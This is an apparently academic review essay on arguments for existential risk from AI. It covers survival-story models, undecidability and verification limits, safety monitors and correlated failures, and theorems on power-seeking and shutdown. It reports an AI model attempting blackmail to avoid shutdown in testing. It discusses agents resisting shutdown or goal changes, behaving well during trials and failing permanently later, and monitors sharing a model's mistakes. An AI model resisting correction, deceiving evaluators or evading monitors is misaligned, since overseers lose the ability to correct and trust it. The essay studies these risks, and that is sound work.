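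Estimates by the forecaster Eli Lifland show how much these routes can matter. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put the chance of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070 at 30%, and the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. He gave the alignment premise a probability of 75%. Cutting that to 5% would reduce the power-seeking risk from 30% to 2%. But if the other routes stayed as likely as before, the total would fall only to 7–12%, and most of it would come from routes that Carlsmith's premises leave out.

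Lifland also objected to how Carlsmith's argument divides up the risk. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong, which Lifland thinks makes survival look like the normal outcome and biases readers towards low estimates. Lifland would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

### Survival stories

Three philosophers have built a whole method on the opposite question. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then list four "survival stories" in which one of the premises fails:

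- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: the systems' goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have such goals.

A cultural plateau would require a political discovery, while alignment and oversight would require technical ones. A technical plateau is possible only if there is something researchers cannot discover.

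Cappelen and colleagues argue against relying on a technical plateau for safety, because AI can help to improve AI, performance has risen predictably with computing power, and millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous enough. Some critics think that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human data to train them on. The three philosophers answer that such obstacles matter less over the next few thousand years, the period they are considering, than over decades. This answer assumes that researchers will eventually overcome obstacles to capability, so the philosophers need a further reason to expect that researchers will not also overcome the obstacles to safety.

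Cappelen and colleagues' case against a cultural plateau is mainly about incentives. Governments disagree about the danger, developers want the rewards, and rivals will carry on if anyone stops. An accident might change this, so they suggest that safety advocates prepare to use one to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, see ethical and practical problems with that plan and think unrest over lost jobs is more likely to produce an enforceable international ban. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in a whole field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. A ban would also have to apply across countries, and angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy.

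Cappelen and colleagues raise four objections to the alignment story. They argue that companies will build AI workers to help one group of people against others, that systems will have reason to compete with people for resources and control, that developers will replace any system that ignores humanity with a more useful one, and that today's alignment methods are weak. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict need not end in destruction. States with conflicting goals usually don't destroy one another, and a father may want enough power to look after his children without wanting as much as possible. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter each other because their powers are comparable, whereas people may have no way to deter a vastly stronger AI system. They add that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail. Their objections are therefore reasons to doubt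 that alignment will succeed, and they would no longer hold if someone solved it.

Their objection to oversight looks more durable because it rests on small risks adding up. Any safeguard, including a human supervisor or an off switch, can fail. If the chance of destruction were 0.1% each year, independently of other years, humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Keeping the total risk below 5% over that time would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 19,500.

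The conclusion changes if people learn fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% in the first year and is a tenth lower each year than the year before, the total risk stays below 10% however long humanity lasts. Cappelen and colleagues expect progress to be less smooth, with new capabilities repeatedly getting ahead of the safeguards for a while. They also argue that developers with safe systems will use the opportunity to build more powerful ones. The first claim predicts how fast two kinds of research will move relative to each other, and Popper's argument gives us reason to distrust such predictions. The second is about incentives, so better safeguards alone would not refute it.

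The philosophers estimate the overall risk by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. At 90% each, the result is 0.01%, and at 10% each, it is about 66%. The philosophers reject the most optimistic figures and think the risk is at least 5%. Raising only the alignment story's chance to 95% would cut the 6.25% estimate to about 0.6% and the 66% estimate to about 3.6%.

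That calculation assumes that any one success is enough. Vredenburgh disputes this in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, using a distinction from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Decisive risks arrive as one abrupt event, while accumulative risks build up through smaller disruptions. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. Banks gradually become more fragile and dependent on each other until a shock brings many of them down. If AI weakens society in the same way, a halt to technical progress might come too late to help. Cappelen and colleagues respond that systems able to cause extinction slowly were already too powerful for the halt to count as a technical plateau in their sense. This reply makes their model consistent with the example, but it also makes a plateau harder to reach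 than the name suggests.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also finds the model too linear and argues that someone with no view either way about the stories should expect a higher risk than it implies. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks the model is more likely to overstate the risk, because it can miss ways to survive, such as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones. Since Carlsmith's method can miss ways to fail, Dung proposes using it to estimate a lower bound on the risk and using the survival stories to estimate an upper bound. The philosophers accept the principle but doubt that they have missed much. The bounds are only as good as the estimates behind them, but the proposal explains why no single list of premises can settle how much risk would remain after a discovery.

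### Common errors

One of the most common mistakes is to read "by default" as "inevitably". Carlsmith writes that suitably intelligent planning agents will by default have incentives to gain power. This describes what to expect if nobody takes effective steps to prevent it. Alignment research is an attempt to take such steps, so reading "by default" as "inevitably" assumes that the research will fail. Svarc suspects a similar mistake in *AI Survival Stories*, which he thinks assumes a default path to destruction that alignment methods must then block.

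People can also mistake an unsolved problem for an insoluble one. Cappelen and colleagues cite a list, kept by the AI company DeepMind, of almost 100 cases in which AI systems met the letter of their instructions but not the purpose. They use it to argue against reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Svarc points out that half the cases are older than that method. He suggests a better argument from the same list, which is that the next method will probably fail too because so many different ones have. But this argument still rests on an observed trend, which one success could end. Cappelen and colleagues later added newer cases, including one in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown during testing. Such cases are good evidence that developers had not solved alignment by then, but much weaker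 evidence about what developers will know in twenty years.

Optimists are more likely to confuse a discovery with its adoption. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* points out that people sometimes fail to solve even easy problems on the first try. Carlsmith compares AI risk to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians were discussing it by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He notes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which could bring a faster response.

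A definition of alignment can also settle the argument. Critch and Krueger (2020) note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that alignment can be relative to one person, an institution or all of humanity. Because their subject is human survival, they treat "misaligned" and "unsurvivable" as equivalent for AI that humanity could not stop once somebody had deployed it. That suits their purpose, but under this definition solving alignment for such systems guarantees survival, and any argument that they would still kill everyone fails automatically.

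The narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned if it does what its developers or users intend, avoids this. By that definition, the AI workers in the first objection of *AI Survival Stories* are aligned if they faithfully serve their employers. Solving alignment therefore does not remove the harm they do to everyone else, which needs another remedy.

### How experts divide the risk

Expert surveys give some idea of how much risk doesn't depend on the alignment premise, although most ask only about total risk. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of 550 people in 2012–14. Specialists in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. AI Impacts reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a later large survey gave a 5–10% chance of extinction from human-level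 AI. Neither result shows how respondents thought the catastrophe would happen.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the answers of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 contacted in August 2020. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. War and misuse together received 26%, "other" scenarios 25%, and three kinds of AI takeover the remaining 49%. If solving alignment prevented every takeover and nothing else, about half the risk would remain. The remaining share could be smaller, because some respondents described their "other" scenario as a variation on one of the takeovers.

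The survey team advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios overlapped. The team also counted catastrophes that humanity could have avoided by using more AI, which many readers would not describe as caused by AI. The respondents worked professionally on AI risk, so their answers may not match those of other AI researchers.

Newer evidence shows how far apart experts are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* quotes one respondent who thought that people worry about evil AI when the most pressing danger is corporations using AI unethically. Another said the current approach will not lead to general AI, and a third thought the biggest risk was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible. These are selected comments, so they can't be used to update the percentages from 2020.

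## Proofs that alignment cannot be guaranteed

Several theorems limit what anyone can prove about an AI system. Because no discovery can overturn a theorem, these results look like the best candidates for an argument that survives any progress in alignment research. But an argument from such a theorem to catastrophe also needs two claims that are not theorems: that the systems developers build meet the theorem's conditions, and that a system without a guarantee is likely to do great harm.

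### Why no procedure can check every program

The best-known results start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure solves it for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When given its own text, the new program would run for ever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run for ever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

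The same limit applies to checking programs for harm:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could take any program and any input and always report correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will ever do harm.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out some harmful act.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T never stops, the new program never reaches the harmful act.
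4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof works for any definition of harm, as long as a program can commit at least one harmful act. It applies even to a superintelligent checker, because a checker running on a computer is still a procedure. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs compute, if some programs have that property and others don't.

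Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this proof to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define containing a system as predicting whether it would harm people and stopping it only if it would. They assume that a superintelligent system could simulate any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes an explicit operation that harms humans. Under those assumptions, no procedure can predict harm correctly in every case, so no procedure can contain the system. But they accept that approximate checks are possible and would leave, at best, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The result is therefore much weaker than the title suggests, since most people would call a system contained if its checker made one mistake in the lifetime of the universe, and the theorem allows such a checker.

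*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers study particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Researchers have also verified that an operating system meets its specification.

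This reply needs a second step, because the same problem arises for a single program if it will run any other program it is given. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed a system of that kind. A more recent article, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, uses similar reasoning to conclude that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. That would significantly restrict AI agents, which now routinely write and run code. The restriction is part of the alignment tax, and developers may not want to accept it.

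### Systems designed to be checkable

A milder restriction is to build only systems that are certain to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always stops. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but in practice this would take far too long even for short inputs. Ten characters of text take up 80 bits, so there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 38 million years.

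Melo and colleagues therefore suggest using a "judge" program to check each output as it appears and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. The system then satisfies the judge by design, whatever the network inside it has learned. This requires extra computation and loses some useful answers. The judge is also hard to write, and the guarantee is worth little if the judge is bad.

Agents complicate this because they call a network repeatedly until they finish a task, which may never happen. Forcing them to stop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that without such a limit, no procedure can reliably estimate the worst possible output of networks that run repeatedly on their own output, even if they are only four units wide. With a limit, the task is possible in principle but still NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method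 for it would also quickly solve a huge range of other difficult problems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly finds that checking a system in one fixed, finite environment is possible but may take impractical amounts of memory, and that no procedure can do it for all finite environments at once.

The theorem about arbitrary programs therefore survives every discovery, but the conclusion that nobody can build a safe AI would fail if researchers found a way to make checkable systems as useful as other systems, and developers adopted them.

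### Guarantees that are sound, complete and quick

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) makes a stronger case because part of it also covers systems that always stop. It proves that no method of certifying alignment can be sound, complete, and tractable, although any two of these are possible together. A sound method never certifies a misaligned system. A complete method certifies every aligned system and covers every possible input. A tractable method checks a system in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the system's size.

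| Property given up | What is still possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A full proof that may take exponentially long | Exact solvers for networks of moderate size |
| Completeness | A quick proof for a limited range of inputs | Methods that calculate upper and lower bounds on the output |
| Soundness | A quick verdict on any system, which is sometimes wrong | Benchmark scores and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour |

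Agarwal gives two reasons why the three conflict: exact checking is NP-hard even for simple networks, and any finite set of tests leaves some inputs untested. Two systems can agree on every test and differ elsewhere, so a verifier that has only the test results must certify both or neither. The argument assumes that the range of inputs is unbounded and that alignment depends on behaviour across all of it. It also assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Finding one would be surprising, but it would remove the first reason. The paper's original version gave a third reason, that networks with identical outputs can differ internally in ways that matter for alignment, but the revised version relies only on the first two.

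To illustrate the trade-off, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output above a threshold throughout a square region. A quick method for calculating bounds proved that it did so for up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. An exact solver could check the whole region for a network this small, so the experiment is better evidence of one quick method's weakness than of the theorem.

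Agarwal also says that the results concern only certification, so developers may still build an aligned system that nobody can certify. Regulators approve medical devices and aircraft controls if the measured error is below an accepted tolerance. Agarwal thinks this method is unavailable for alignment because there is no formal target to measure error against. The lack of a target is a serious problem for aligning a system with "human values", but less so for a developer who wants a system to stay within a list of approved actions.

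Filters, such as Melo and colleagues' judge, are also limited. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that filtering harmful prompts and answers efficiently from outside a model faces serious computational barriers. Unlike the halting proof, this proof is conditional, because it relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are conjectures about which calculations are infeasible. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the model or change how it works. Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, which gives developers a reason to build safety into the model instead of adding it afterwards.

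### Guarantees about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious programme for building AI systems whose safety can be checked. In this programme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can audit. Guarantees of this kind already exist in narrow fields such as collision avoidance for robots.

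The proof applies to the world model, and the world may differ from it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the damage this does. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For an error rate of one in a million, this guarantees a 99% probability of safety over 10,000 steps but only about 37% over a million. The true probability may be higher, since an error in the model does not necessarily cause harm.

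Sceptics reply that the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out elaborate plans, that would show accurate models are possible. The second answer is weaker, because the AI's model might be in a form that no human could audit. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose listing many ways people might behave and requiring the system to be safe under all of them, which could rule out much useful work.

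Smaller guarantees also depend on premises that can fail. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate that proves a limit on how far small edits to a text can change a language model system's internal representation of it. The proof is always valid, but its premise held for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, which an attacker would presumably choose.

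Conditional guarantees can still be very valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. No theorem about bridges covers every load and river. Engineers also depend on software that no general procedure could verify. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that people would have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system might be able to do, not on computability theory.

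### Goals that cannot satisfy everyone

Other theorems concern the choice of goal. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) discusses proofs that no single ranking of outcomes can meet every demand that seems reasonable. The most famous is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting method can combine individual rankings into a satisfactory ranking for society. Eckersley thinks this theorem may not apply to AI systems, since it assumes, among other things, that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. He relies more on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

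One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible demands contradict each other. The numbers here are only illustrations:

1. Some population of people with wonderful lives, all at welfare 100, is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Raise everyone in it to 101 and add a very large group at welfare 1. The original people gain and the new lives are worth living, so the outcome is no worse.
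3. Now put everyone at 2 instead. If the added group was large enough, concern for equality makes this at least as good.
4. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. Everybody gains, so this is better.

The last population is therefore better than the first. But lives at welfare 3 are barely worth living, so the first demand implies that the last population can't be better.

A machine with one fixed ranking must violate at least one of these demands. Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because their judgements contain the same conflict. Eckersley recommends giving the machine an uncertain objective, such as a 70% probability that one outcome is better than another. He proves that in a cycle of n comparisons, at least one demand still has at least a 1/n chance of being violated (25% here). But a machine with an uncertain objective can at least ask a person or do nothing.

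This theorem alone gives little reason to expect a catastrophe. Eckersley also applies it to the formula that Britain's National Health Service uses to value extra years of life, and hospitals still make decisions. Alignment in the narrow sense also remains possible, because developers or users can intend something that violates one of the demands. No discovery can overturn the theorem, but it rules out only a goal that looks right to everybody in every case.

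### Großmann's three claims

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, combines these results into a broader case against relying on alignment:

- Alignment is ill-defined, because human values conflict, change over time and may change under the influence of AI itself. Judging a system by its results doesn't solve this. If an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, its developers would have considered it aligned, and later harm from transformers would not show that they were wrong.
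- Alignment is not solvable in general. Even with an agreed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Großmann cites the limits on verification and filtering, and adds that training can reward a system for looking aligned.
- Alignment is not sufficient. An AI that keeps every rule might still explain an unfamiliar computer system to a group of hackers and so make their attack feasible, and groups of individually aligned agents can behave badly together.

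The first claim is strongest against the wider definitions of alignment. Großmann accepts that a target fixed in advance is testable in principle, and that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. "Not solvable" therefore means that no guarantee covers every situation. He rightly defends worst-case theorems as the standard for anyone who wants such a guarantee, but a system without one could still never cause a disaster. The third claim doesn't depend on the theorems or on the second claim, and the evidence for it has to come from how people and institutions use AI.

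Großmann doubts that guaranteed safe AI can fill the gap, because it relies on an accurate world model, which is a strong assumption in open and changing surroundings. He also considers the objection that nearly perfect alignment would be good enough. He mainly answers that rare failures accumulate when a system acts on a huge scale, and he thinks replication and competitive pressure could make them worse.

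### Rare failures at scale

Suppose an AI system fails once in every billion actions, and all its copies together take a trillion actions. The expected number of failures is

10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000

This is correct whether or not the failures are independent, but it doesn't indicate how severe they are. Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to the essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. One crash doesn't cause the next, and investigators have time to learn from each. The essay warns that fatalities per kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, and that AI developers will not have that long.

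A thousand failures amount to an existential catastrophe only if a single failure can be irreversible or if many failures tend to happen together. Suppose the failures are independent. If one in a million is irreversible, the chance of an irreversible failure is about 0.1%. If one in a hundred is irreversible, the expected number of irreversible failures is ten, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 22,000. The argument therefore depends much more on the share of failures that are irreversible than on the total number.

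Correlation between failures changes the risk even when the expected number of failures stays the same. Suppose the trillion actions consist of a million moments at which a million identical copies act at once. At each moment, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that every copy fails, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is still 1,000, but there is a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance of at least a million at once. A society that could easily cope with a thousand scattered failures might not survive a million simultaneous ones.

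Correlated failures also weaken safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant parts that each fail independently with probability 1/n will both fail with probability 1/n². If a monitor as reliable as the system checked every action and failed independently, the expected number of uncaught failures in a trillion actions would fall from 1,000 to one-millionth. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model and makes the same mistakes, the number stays at 1,000.

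The calculation also treats failures as accidents. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the uncertainty in alignment is partly adversarial, so the 0.1% of cases where a system fails a benchmark matter more than the 99.9% where it passes. An attacker who finds one input that causes a failure can reuse it on every copy of the system, which makes the average failure rate a poor measure of the danger.

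A technical discovery could defeat the argument from scale by making failures rare enough or by making monitors fail independently of the systems they watch. Regulation could also weaken the argument without improving alignment. For example, regulators might require developers to release each new model to a small number of users first, so that a shared fault appeared before millions of copies had it. Such a rule works best against faults that appear early. A power-seeking system would have reason to behave well during the trial and to make any later failure permanent.

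## Whether capable agents will seek power whatever their goals

Accidental failures are easier to plan for than a system that works against its overseers. The usual reason for expecting such systems is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for very different goals. This argument looks likely to survive progress in alignment research because people can apply it without knowing an agent's goals.

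In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. His later short version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), describes a program whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the original argument already allowed that designers might counteract them.

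*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five means that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. Even a very modest goal could lead an agent to want more resources. An agent that has made the 32 paperclips it wanted could use spare resources to check its count, and then check again, as long as checking didn't take away from anything else it cared about.

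Bostrom describes instrumental convergence as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. Another applies when its designers are competent enough to reliably give it the goal they choose, because people can then predict that it will pursue that goal. Convergence is most useful when nobody can make that prediction.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose a household robot can either shut down permanently or keep running. If it keeps running, it chooses to make tea, sweep the floor or sort the post, and does only that job from then on. The robot values each of these four outcomes differently, but nobody knows how it ranks them.

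There are 24 ways to rank four endings, and "off" comes top in six of them. In the other 18, the robot does best by keeping running. Three-quarters of the possible rankings therefore favour staying on, even though none of these robots needs to value its own survival. If keeping running leaves k endings open and shutting down leaves one, the share is

k / (k + 1)

With a thousand endings open, this is 99.9%.

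Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a general version of this result for Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They defined a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If each ending in the robot example has a random value between 0 and 1, the best of three endings is worth 0.75 on average and a single ending is worth 0.5, so the robot has more power if it keeps running.

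The proof starts with any set of rewards that makes shutting down best. Swapping the rewards for "off" and "tea" then makes it best to keep running. This pairs each set that favours shutdown with a different set that favours running, so at least half of all rearrangements of the rewards favour running. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) used additional swaps to raise "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" in a toy environment much like the robot's. They also extended the reasoning from perfect planners to many imperfect ones, and suggested that perhaps only one in a million sets of rewards would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

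The 2021 theorem is narrower than the title of its paper, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", suggests. It covers agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, and the main result about avoiding shutdown is for agents that care about the distant future as much as the present. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which the move that gives more power is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals, because it is a detour for the rest. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

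### How training changes the odds

Three-quarters of the rankings favour keeping running, but that is the probability that the robot will do so only if every ranking is equally likely. Developers try to make some goals much more likely than others. Suppose they want the robot to prefer "off" whenever they ask it to shut down, and they succeed with probability s. If every failure leaves the robot with a random ranking, the probability that it keeps running is

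(1 − s) × k / (k + 1)

With three other endings and no attempt at alignment, the probability is 75%. If developers succeed at alignment 99% of the time, it falls to 0.75%. Adding a thousand more endings would raise it only to about 1%, because the second factor can't exceed 1. The theorem describes what a robot with a random goal would probably do, while alignment researchers aim to make such robots rare. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

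In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theorem to account for training. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, they considered only sets of rewards consistent with perfect behaviour during training, and assumed that an agent was equally likely to learn any of them. These sets can assign any reward to situations the agent never met in training, so the swapping argument still works for those situations.

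*What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines whether such theorems support fears of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad, who also wrote *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds it implausible that every untested goal is equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. This is a good objection, but how far good behaviour extends to new situations is an empirical question, and developers cannot safely test it by giving a model a real opportunity to take control of the world.

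### From useful to worth pursuing

Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses this example to distinguish the claim that having power would be useful to an agent from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. Whether the pursuit is rational depends on the time and effort required, the risks and the alternatives.

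The robot example shows how much risk matters. Suppose a robot that refuses to shut down has a probability r of being destroyed, which is worth 0 to it, while each ending is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The share of goals that favour keeping running is now

0.75 × (1 − r)

This is 60% if the risk is one in five, 50% if it is one in three, and 7.5% if it is nine in ten.

Gallow also calculates what an agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. In a single decision, it is just as likely to prefer any act A to any act B as to prefer B to A. With three or more acts, it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, because averaging over several possible results makes an act less likely to look extremely good or extremely bad. If an act has four equally likely results, the spread of its possible values is half that of an act with one certain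 result (√(4 × ¼²) = ½). In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent has a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each of three acts. Gallow points out that becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, so this bias doesn't clearly favour the means on Bostrom's list.

Defenders can answer that instrumental convergence is mainly about how some acts put an agent in a better position for later ones, which a single decision leaves out. Gallow does find that over several decisions, agents with random desires are biased towards keeping those desires and towards acts that give them more choices later. These results support part of Bostrom's thesis, but Gallow thinks they give at best weak support to the conclusion that superintelligence will probably cause a catastrophe.

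Some critics want the argument to be more specific about goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice all the others for one. To expect an AI system to disempower humanity, we would need to believe that power is useful to it and that it cares little enough about people to accept that result. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two leading kinds supports the dangerous version of his thesis.

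Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers the whole range that another does and extends it a little in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose that position, and will even accept a small enough risk to reach it. Survival comes close to meeting this condition, since a robot that can switch itself off later gives up very little by staying on now.

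Gallow had objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is valuable. If power means being able to pursue your ends at no cost, then it is useful, but so is anything free that might help, even birthday candles. Tarsney answers that his results also predict behaviour, because they show that agents will take risks to gain power.

Most real choices do not meet Tarsney's condition, because gaining some options means losing others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" rules out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. If an agent values the outcomes it likes at 1 and the others at 0, its expected results are:

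| What the agent likes | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. We therefore can't predict which option an agent will treat as more powerful unless we know how easy it is to please.

This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Almost every goal would then favour taking that chance, unless the agent already expects to do very well or stands to lose a great deal by trying. But Tarsney thinks convergence may be little help in predicting how agents would behave in a world more like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

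### Whether agents protect their goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They accept that an agent is irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. But an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so giving it up is not irrational in this sense. For example, a stamp-collecting agent that lets engineers turn it into a coin collector no longer has the goal of collecting stamps. If they are right, a rational agent need not resist developers who want to correct its goals.

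In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter called this a debate over words. The commenter was worried about systems that want things incompatible with human values, and want them the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. An engineer could similarly reply that if a system chooses actions by estimating how many stamps each will produce, it will count the stamps it would lose by letting engineers change its goal. It will then refuse the change, even if agreeing would not have been irrational.

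This reply is convincing for systems that choose actions in that way, but many AI systems may not do so. Bostrom himself lists cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals, such as adopting a goal of keeping promises so that others will trust it. In any case, Southan and colleagues' argument does not undermine the reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, since an agent can have those reasons without protecting its goals.

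### Shutdown and its alignment tax

An agent that misbehaves may try to stop people from switching it off. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares whether it has interfered with the button only because of the consequences.

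*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this leaves out the request to shut down. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster should take it into account. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes also breaks Thornley's condition, because ignoring a request matters to it. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it when he asks. He writes that the dog doesn't always do what he wants, but is no danger to him.

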